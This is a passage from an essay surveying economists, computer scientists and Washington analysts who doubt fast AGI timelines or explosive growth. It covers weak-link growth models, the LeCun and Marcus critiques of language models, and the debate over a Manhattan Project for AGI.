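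Acemoglu has changed his emphasis more than his estimate. In May 2026, according to Digital Today, he said his view had changed little in two years, citing the lack of any clear effect on employment or layoffs. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), looking at productivity data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise judge that AI has contributed little to aggregate growth so far. In June, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that most research on AI and productivity exaggerates the gains because it studies easy, well-defined tasks. That is a good reason not to use the largest experimental results in his formula. He thinks the large gains would come from work that nobody could do before, much as podcasts expanded the demand for news.

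By October, Acemoglu had a different worry, that the labs are producing "distorted intelligence", which pursues goals on its own but lacks the general good fit with its surroundings that he associates with real intelligence. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the debate, in which he also says he has "no doubt" that current models have impressive capabilities.

### Weak links

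Economists often forecast slow growth even when they expect much stronger AI than Acemoglu did. Suppose an analyst spends an hour drafting each report and an hour checking it. If AI makes the drafting instant, she finishes twice as many reports, but further improvements in drafting won't raise her output because each report still takes an hour to check.

Economists can write this as a harmonic mean. If output depends equally on two tasks, and A and B are how productive people are at each, then

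Y = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

When A and B are both 1, output is 1. Raising A to 10 lifts output to 1.82, raising it to 100 lifts output to 1.98, and an infinite A gives 2. An AI researcher who finds the difference between a hundredfold and a millionfold improvement in task A enormous and an economist who sees little change in output can therefore both be right.

Jones calls the slow steps weak links. His illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, however well everything else worked. With Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford, he has turned the idea into numbers. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy. Output is then multiplied by

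(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Setting both *s* and σ to one half gives the doubling in the analyst's case. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at one half, infinitely productive software would add about 2%. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP rises by just under a fifth.

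The result is very sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.5, automating all cognitive work raises GDP by 50%. At 0.75, GDP more than triples, and at 1 the gain has no limit. The evidence for a low value comes from economies where machines could do only some things, and it may not hold for one where AI can do most. The calculation also holds everything else fixed, so it leaves out accountants who retrain as nurses and the extra machines a richer country could afford.

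Looking at the longer run, Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The benefit came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. They then simulate the same process with AI, letting it automate research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. People with short timelines would find even this second path slow, though it is very fast by ordinary economic standards.

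These simulations rest on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The general argument about weak links would still hold, but the dates in the simulations deserve little trust.

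The last few tasks matter most. If 5% of tasks always need a person, making the other 95% infinitely productive multiplies output by about 3.6 when σ is 0.3. Growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that these might include running a kindergarten, rewiring a renovated building, or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

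Weak links may slow the growth of output, but Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they may also make AI's risks arrive sooner, because an attacker has to damage only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system.

### Cowen's human bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen of George Mason University is harder for insiders to dismiss, because he likes their technology and largely trusts their claims about it. He says his optimism about what AI can do is a weighted average of what he hears, often from people working in the field. Even so, in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point.

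Part of Cowen's reasoning is the cost disease, an old finding that sectors which don't become more productive take up a growing share of the economy. When factories became efficient, manufactured goods became cheap, and people spent more of their money on things like schools and hospitals. Much of GDP now comes from slow, often government-subsidised sectors that Cowen expects to adopt AI late or use it badly. To convince "an AI guy" of this, Cowen invited him to sit in on a university faculty senate meeting. As AI makes other sectors more productive, the slow sectors' share of GDP grows.

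He also thinks that people will increasingly limit how much AI can add to output. If AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, the number of new drugs will depend on how quickly the Food and Drug Administration approves them. In an office, the slowest member of a team of people and AIs will soon be a person, so making the AI smarter will add little to what the team produces.

Most of the bottlenecks in Jones's model are tasks that machines can't yet do well, so better AI reduces them. Cowen's are officials and reluctant colleagues who slow things down for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability, so a more capable machine doesn't remove them. But his argument assumes that firms keep people in the process. He makes an exception for specialised calculations that the AI can do without working with anyone, and short timelines in effect assume that this exception will grow to cover much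 of the economy.

Two of Cowen's other arguments are weaker. He says that people who can't explain why growth stays so close to 2% shouldn't confidently predict a rate far from it. That is sensible advice, but world growth sped up greatly with the Industrial Revolution, so its steadiness since then can't rule out another change. He also observed that market prices didn't reflect an expectation of rapid transformation, which was evidence about what investors believed in February 2025.

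An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would leave people only about 16% richer after thirty years than they would otherwise have been, which is less dramatic than Cowen's claim that, with compounding, it would make the world very different in a few decades. His view has changed little since. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a recent talk in which he still expects human bottlenecks to hold growth to about 2.5%.

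### What it would take for growth to explode

Many economists and modellers think growth could be much higher. Tom Davidson defines explosive growth as 30% a year, as do Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI. At that rate the world economy doubles every two to three years, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* explains.

Firms today can build more machines but not more people, so each additional machine has fewer people to work with it and adds less output. If AI can do whatever a worker does, firms can build workers too, and more output pays for more AI workers, which produce more output. If some of them do research, each generation is also better than the last. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review models in which this loop makes the growth rate keep rising.

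This argument depends on AI replacing people across nearly the whole economy, including in research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. They estimate a roughly 50% chance of it by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed, a much more cautious forecast than their reputation among economists would suggest.

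GATE, Epoch AI's simulation of an AI economy, produces very fast growth at a much earlier stage of automation. Epoch AI's modellers say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that they were surprised growth could exceed 20% a year with AI doing only 30% of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30% a year required AI to do about 50 to 70% of those tasks.

This looks incompatible with Jones and Tonetti, who estimate that infinitely productive AI doing a third of the economy's work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Part of the difference is how quickly the gain arrives. A gain of that size would add less than one percentage point a year to growth over twenty years, but would be a large boom if it came in one. The boom would end unless AI kept taking over more tasks, so whether explosive growth can last still depends on weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past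 each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

Jones also helped write *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute that describes three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. An economist who believes in weak links can therefore still get double-digit growth from a model if automation is fast enough.

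*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) examines whether those assumptions are realistic. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas think the explosion in capabilities is already happening, and they agree that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth from inputs that seem innocuous. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They have bet that American GDP per person won't grow by 15% in any year through 2033.

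Some economists say that double-digit growth needs five things at once: AI must automate work quickly across the whole economy; people must keep spending heavily on what it automates; someone must be able to buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it; AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value; and AI must automate research well enough for technological progress to take off. Technologists most easily overlook the condition about spending. When a product becomes almost free, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements to it add less to GDP. The five conditions aren't independent, though, because an AI that could do every job would go a long way towards meeting several of them.

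Moll and Imas suggest thinking about how rich people would become before thinking about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, which already sounds like a revolution. Growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Dario Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to plan for the economy doubling repeatedly in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas equate with growth of 100% a year. Moll and Imas's main explanation for such forecasts is that people extrapolate from their immediate environment to the rest of the economy, which is also the charge of parochialism.

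### Asking both sides the same question

If the two sides disagree about growth only because they expect different AI, they should agree once they assume the same AI. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

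Respondents forecast how they expected the American economy to develop, then how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes prize-worthy books and outperforms every freelance programmer, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having these abilities only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how much society would use it.

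The medians for annual GDP growth were:

| | Expected, 2025–29 | Rapid AI, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | Rapid AI, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average and moderate progress 47%, so they did not expect AI to stall. They most often attributed modest growth to slow and uneven diffusion, followed by problems such as ageing populations and trade wars, and by shortages of energy and chips.

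Respondents' forecasts varied more when they all assumed the same rapid progress in AI capabilities. Karger and colleagues calculate that disagreement about the long run comes mainly from different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it will arrive. Most of this disagreement is among members of the same group. Under rapid progress, the median economist's own range for the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, which includes the AI experts' median of 5.3%. An economist who became convinced of short timelines might therefore still reject the San Francisco view of their economic consequences.

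The survey's sample is weak. Only about 3% of the experts contacted finished the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known. The survey also closed before most of this year's advances, so the 14% estimate looks dated. The forecasts that assume rapid progress should have aged better, because they didn't depend on how likely that progress was.

Even the AI experts' forecasts were far below the growth rates that insiders mention in public. Assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert saw a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 9.3%, a figure below the bottom of Amodei's range. A few gave much higher numbers. Either the best-known forecasters in San Francisco are unusual even among people who work on AI, or the 27 industry employees who completed the eight-hour economics survey are not representative of that group.

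## Academic computer scientists on whether current methods lead to AGI

The economists assume very capable AI and estimate its effect on output. Several well-known computer scientists and cognitive scientists doubt that the labs' current methods will produce it. They mostly object to large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and most of them also explain why Silicon Valley doesn't share their doubts. Some of their predictions have already failed, but their points about reliability, physical work and learning on the job have held up better.

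### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, makes the charge of parochialism more bluntly than most. At the AI-Pulse conference in Paris in December 2025, he said that Silicon Valley was "completely hypnotised" by generative AI. Sifted and Fortune (2025) word the rest of the remark differently, but both report him saying that this kind of research has to happen outside the Valley, in Paris. He had just left Meta after twelve years, first as founding director of its research lab, FAIR, and then as chief AI scientist.

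LeCun has since offered an explanation for the hypnosis. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he told the 2026 VivaTech conference that the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk doing anything different. A month later, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he called the result "a trench that everybody is digging". This is a better argument than the insult, because a lab director with private doubts about LLMs might still keep building them for fear that a rival would pull ahead while the lab explored something else. If so, the labs' enormous spending is only weak evidence that LLMs lead to AGI.

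His technical argument starts from how little of the world reaches a model through text. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, describes his claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun has often put numbers on this. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, which comes to

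16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or about as much data as a large language model's training text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. Counting bytes flatters the child, since each moment of vision looks much like the last. LeCun answers that this repetition is exactly what allows a system to learn, because nobody can learn anything from pure noise.

How much physical knowledge text lacks is an empirical question, and LeCun's best-known example of such a gap proved wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

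Another of his arguments concerned long answers. If each word a model writes has an independent chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words is right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one word in a thousand wrong and can't recover from an error, an answer of 1,000 words comes out right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 words almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that errors are irrecoverable doesn't fit current models, which often notice a mistake and go back. They also solve hard problems more often when they write at length first.

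LeCun concedes that LLMs are useful and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but he says they are "simply not a path to human-level intelligence".

### What LeCun's company has shown

LeCun founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris to pursue his alternative to LLMs. He chose the city deliberately and took no Silicon Valley venture capital, according to PodRocket's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Jeff Bezos's investment firm was one of the lead investors, so AMI still has American technology money. Like his opponents, LeCun now has a large financial interest in being right about LLMs.

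AMI builds world models, which predict how a scene will change when a robot or person acts in it. LeCun's design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It doesn't predict the next image pixel by pixel, because much of an image, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, is both unpredictable and irrelevant. It compresses each image into a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list. To plan, the system searches for the actions that minimise

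‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the list it predicts the actions will lead to and g is the list for a picture of the goal.

This works poorly for long tasks, because small prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows very quickly. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, stack several such models. The top model predicts furthest ahead, in the least detail, and passes the first stage of its plan down as a subgoal. In a simulated maze, three levels raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73%, with less computation. Abstraction without subgoals reached only about 22%, and subgoals without abstraction reached a little over half of the full system's rate. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. Zhang and colleagues, all affiliated with AMI, also found that the method planned better on recordings of real robots, but they haven't yet used it to control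 one.

A more ambitious paper, *RoboJEPA*, came out the same week from Meta's FAIR and partners in Montreal, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) credits it to AMI. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models on about 15,000 hours of robot video and found that prediction error falls predictably as computing power increases. On a real robot arm, the larger models were better at grasping, lifting and moving objects. Only models with at least two billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after picking up an object, while smaller ones often dropped it.

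*RoboJEPA* supports LeCun's design but weakens his claim that Silicon Valley is a monoculture, because a company there kept developing his idea after he left. The models also improved with more data and computing, which is the Valley's usual approach. But picking up and moving an object is still very far from the work of a plumber or a nurse.

General-purpose models are also moving into robotics. Le Fil Robotique's *GPT-6-Astra a-t-il atteint l'intelligence incarnée ?* (2026) summarises a technical report in which researchers tested OpenAI's model on 12 robotics benchmarks. They call its performance unprecedented, though Le Fil Robotique notes that their abstract gives no scores. In one set-up, the model does the high-level reasoning and directs a separate controller that moves the robot. If this arrangement works well, AI could gain physical skills without researchers abandoning language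 models.

AMI has no comparable product. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase". FutureSearch expects a first public release around May 2028 and gives a 15% chance that an AMI system will beat frontier LLMs on a recognised benchmark before 2028, though it acknowledges a belief in LLMs that may bias the forecast. AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, says world models complement LLMs rather than replace them, a much milder position than LeCun's.

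LeCun, who rejects language models in favour of world models, predicts that the industry will recognise this change of paradigm by early 2027. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes other computer scientists turning to world models too. However, this year's most impressive results still came from descendants of language models.

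### The 76% in the AAAI survey

Many other researchers share LeCun's view. The usual evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published in March 2025 in the report of its panel on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

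The result is strong evidence against the claim that all experts expect AGI from bigger models. But the respondents chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of the field, and researchers who have spent their careers on other methods have their own reasons to hope scaling fails. The question also didn't cover when AGI would arrive, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI in 2030 by some other method.

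The wording is also dated. In 2024, "scaling up current AI approaches" suggested training larger models on more text. Since then the labs have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models reason at length before answering, search the web, run code and work in teams. Some respondents would call this scaling and others a new approach. The 76% may therefore have been right about the method they had in mind without saying much about the one the labs now use.

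### Mitchell and Marcus on what good performance proves

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions what a model's high test score measures. Human abilities tend to go together, so when a person passes the bar exam, we can infer a lot about what else that person can do. We can't safely infer as much from a model's score, because its abilities may not go together in the same way.

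With Martha Lewis, Mitchell tested this on puzzles of the form "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" When they gave the same puzzles in a scrambled alphabet, people coped well but GPT-4 did much worse, which suggests that it had relied partly on familiarity with the normal alphabet. In a 2025 study of puzzles made of coloured grids, Mitchell and other colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 could match people's accuracy when it received the grids as text. But o3's explanations relied on accidental features of the examples more often than people's did, and less often captured the rule the puzzles' designers had intended.

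Mitchell criticizes the AI world more for its academic discipline than for its location. In a 2024 essay for *Science*, she wrote that AI researchers often treat intelligence as a general power to achieve goals, while biologists and psychologists see it as a collection of abilities adapted to a body and a way of life. On the second view, "superintelligence" isn't obviously a single quantity that a lab can keep increasing.

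The weaker versions of this argument have become less plausible. Sceptics could once attribute most of a model's success to having seen similar questions in training, but in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems, whose answers they couldn't have memorised. Mitchell's own point still holds, because proving a theorem doesn't show that a system can run a clinic, though critics now have to show where the systems' skill ends.

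Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychologist at New York University, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle cases like those in their training data but fail unpredictably on others. He wants developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does. In *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he argues that the industry exaggerates because doing so attracts investment.

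Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* is the most quoted failed forecast in this debate. Marcus says he meant a wall in reliability, and the essay does discuss reliability, but readers who took its title as a guide to the next four years would have been badly surprised. He has also bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI won't manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and Marcus looks likely to lose on that one. He looks much safer on others, such as writing a Pulitzer-quality book.

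Marcus predicted that in 2025 companies would hype AI agents endlessly and that the agents would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. He was broadly right, but *AI 2027* described the agents of mid-2025 in much the same way, so the result doesn't favor Marcus over his opponents. METR's measurements also partly support both sides. In its original 2025 study, the task length at which a model succeeded 80% of the time was about a fifth of the length at which it succeeded half the time, but both lengths were growing at a similar pace. Reliability therefore lags behind capability but is improving. For jobs in which a 1% failure rate is unacceptable, that gap could still last for years.

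Marcus can claim one partial success, because the labs now let their models run code and check proofs with formal software, which he regards as the hybrid of neural and symbolic methods he has always wanted. But insiders can reply that a missing ingredient isn't much of an obstacle if a lab can add it in months.

### Brooks on robots

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has published predictions with specific dates since 2018 and grades them every January. He also co-founded a warehouse-robot company in the San Francisco Bay Area, so he isn't a geographic outsider. He attributes much of the region's enthusiasm to fear of missing out and fear of looking foolish later for having been pessimistic.

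Brooks thinks that when people see a machine perform one task, they assume it has the wider competence a person would need to do it. He also distrusts exponential curves. Between 2002 and 2007, Apple raised the iPod's storage from 10 to 160 gigabytes, roughly doubling it with each increase. On that curve, storage would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. Apple stopped because customers had no use for more. This is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it applies poorly to AI because there is still demand for more capable workers.

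Brooks's argument about hands is much stronger. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticises companies that hope to teach robots manual skills by showing them videos of people at work. Human hands have thousands of touch sensors, and people constantly adjust their grip by feel, but video doesn't record any of this. Language and image models could learn from data that people had been collecting in the right form for decades. No such collection exists for touch. Brooks also warns that large walking robots are dangerous when they fall, and advises people to stay at least three metres away from them.

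Nothing in 2026 has overturned this. *RoboJEPA* shows that robots can learn useful things from video and recorded movements, but its real-world tests are the simple ones that Brooks would expect to succeed first. Driverless taxis are a partial exception, since they now work in ordinary San Francisco traffic, but a car mostly has to avoid touching things. How much this matters for short timelines depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means the ability to do cognitive work, as most insiders intend, a machine could qualify without manual dexterity.

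### Large models as cultural technologies

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the idea that AI is developing into a mind. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, they compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that other people have produced. A market price summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a language model does something similar with what millions of people have written. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when a model will become smarter than the people who use it.

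Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, supports the argument with an experiment. She and her colleagues asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The options included a ruler, which is a drawing tool like the compass, and a teapot, which has a round base. Even young children usually picked the teapot, but the models did so less reliably. Gopnik thinks models are excellent at passing on what people have found out, while children find things out by acting on the world.

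Farrell, a political scientist, applied the same thinking to the believers in 2023, when he argued that people who fear superintelligence and people who want to hasten it resemble the two sides of a religious schism, sharing a faith that most outsiders don't hold. LeCun also makes the cultural argument, calling LLMs a way to disseminate knowledge rather than generate it and likening critics of LLMs to those who resisted the printing press.

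This claim was weakened most in 2026, when models settled open problems in mathematics, which a printing press can't do. The proofs may recombine methods that people invented, but much human mathematics does too. The historical comparison therefore no longer works as an argument that models can't discover anything. It is still useful for thinking about who gains and loses when information becomes easier to get, and here the four overlap with Narayanan and Kapoor.

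### AGI as the wrong goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a research goal, whether or not it is close. They argue that shared use of the term creates an "illusion of consensus", because researchers mean quite different things by it. In their view, vague goals also produce bad science, because an experiment can't fail if nobody has said what would count as failure. Developers who promise a system for everything can also put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.

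"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" comes closest to the charge of parochialism when it describes a "goal lottery," in which money, prestige or luck decides what a field pursues. Its examples are definitions of AGI based on economic value and the competition for top benchmark scores. The paper recommends that the field pursue many specific goals and let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

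Progress in 2026 doesn't refute an argument about what researchers ought to want. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they cite the field's long neglect of neural networks, but this example also shows that a field's skepticism can be as parochial as its optimism. The people who kept believing in neural networks were a small, like-minded group whom most experts thought wrong, and they turned out to be right.

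### How long would a new paradigm take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues against the common inference that AGI must be far away if, as the critics say, it needs a new idea as important as the language model.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for guessing how long something will last when all we know is how long it has lasted already. If *t* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of another within *s* years is

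s / (t + s)

The transformer dates from 2017, nine years earlier. The rule therefore gives an even chance of an equally important idea within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. It gives a one-in-four chance within about five years of an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. He thinks the true wait would be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than before and AI is starting to help them. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but labs spent most of that time building up computing power they now have.

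This refutes the claim that a missing paradigm makes AGI too distant to worry about. It gives less support to people who expect AGI by 2029, since a one-in-four chance is still low. The result also depends on how long ago the field went wrong. Alexander's own history lists the multilayer neural network under 1967, and for an advance of that size the same rule gives a one-in-four chance within about twenty years. The rule also doesn't show whether one new idea would be enough.

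Alexander's second argument is that labs will look for new paradigms when they need them. LLMs still improve with scale, so companies have little reason to bet on anything else. If progress stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, then resume progress at the old pace. This assumes that one of those proposals works. The monoculture LeCun describes would make that less likely, since a field where everyone pursues the same approach has few alternatives ready. But AMI's billion dollars and Meta's robot models make the monoculture less complete, which slightly strengthens Alexander's argument.

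The success of LLMs is the main reason anyone has short timelines, and METR's curve measures LLM-based systems. If these systems stalled well short of AGI, the curve would be of very little use for predicting the progress of whatever came next.

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience, is probably the best candidate for a missing idea. Developers generally freeze a model's internal settings before release, so it can keep notes about a job but doesn't get better at it as a new employee would. Readers of Astral Codex Ten raised this in reply to Alexander, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that nobody can turn a system that learned by imitation into one that truly goes on learning. Another reader answered that the problem is less urgent because labs train a new model every couple of months. Frequent retraining works for skills that every customer needs,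 such as programming, but less well for a single firm's unwritten knowledge, which no lab can put into its next general model unless somebody first writes it down.

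## Washington analysts against an AGI race and a Manhattan Project

Computer scientists had not agreed on whether current methods lead to AGI when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that the United States try to build AGI before China does. Many security analysts objected. Some doubt that AGI is near, but their main complaint is that a forecast popular in San Francisco was becoming national strategy, and that the strategy could fail even if the forecast came true.

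### The Commission's proposal

The Commission's report made 32 recommendations. The first, as MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the US Army's secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The Commission proposed a looser arrangement, in which private companies would do the building. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the project's supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

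This rested on the premise that the first country to reach AGI gains a large and lasting lead. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. Much of the later argument was about whether the country that exploits a technology best is usually the one that invented it.

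The Commission offered little to support the premise. On the day the report came out, The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers the politics of AI, complained of "threadbare evidence" for a militarised race. The Commission also defined AGI loosely. It described systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", a much higher standard. A programme could declare success by the lower standard while still years from meeting the higher one.

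The idea suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners the following February and described a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating the industry. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI.

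### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Five months before the Commission's report, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a young researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published the fullest argument for the race, a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, "most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs". He presented that concentration as a reason to trust them, while critics of short timelines regard it as a reason for suspicion. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) also quotes his prediction that superintelligence would become America's most important national defence project.

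Aschenbrenner makes the military case in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. He argues that once AI automates AI research, the leading country will have the equivalent of billions of scientists, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He thinks it might even defeat nuclear deterrence, if better sensors found every submarine and swarms of tiny drones disabled missiles before launch.

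It may seem odd that so short a lead could matter so much. The reason is that insiders expect progress to be exponential. If a capability doubles every *d* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader's advantage is

2^(L/d)

METR puts the recent doubling time for the length of software tasks AI can complete at about four months. At that rate, a three-month lead means AI that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long, and a two-year lead means tasks 64 times as long. If AI research by AI shortened the doubling time to one month, a three-month lead would mean tasks 8 times as long. So a lead that matters little today could matter a lot during rapid self-improvement. But this calculation doesn't show how the ability to complete longer tasks would translate into military power.

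Aschenbrenner didn't assume that America would win the race. He thought China could manufacture adequate chips and build power stations faster than the United States, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as America has in total. He thought it could steal the rest of what it needed because security at the American labs was so poor. He wanted the government to lock the labs down and expected it to run some kind of AGI project itself by 2027 or 2028.

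He also argues, though his critics often leave this out, that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let a country pause for six months to make sure its AI systems are under control. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see what it could gain by cheating. The arms control agreements of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have changed much. An agreement to halt AI just short of superintelligence would be more like total nuclear disarmament, where the first side to cheat gains an enormous advantage. He therefore wants the democracies to get clearly ahead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

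*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviews the forecasts Aschenbrenner put dates on and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected the United States to tighten security, but it loosened some export controls. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in Kokotajlo's forecasts. It matters more in Aschenbrenner's case because a plan for a national AGI project depends on governments behaving as predicted.

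### A race with no finish line

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University responded to advocates of an AGI race in Foreign Affairs in September 2025. Their essay, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, shows how far the idea of imminent AGI had spread in Washington. One senator had told a hearing that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. Another had introduced a bill requiring the Pentagon to set up an AGI steering committee. Days before Trump's second inauguration, Altman told him that AGI would arrive during his term.

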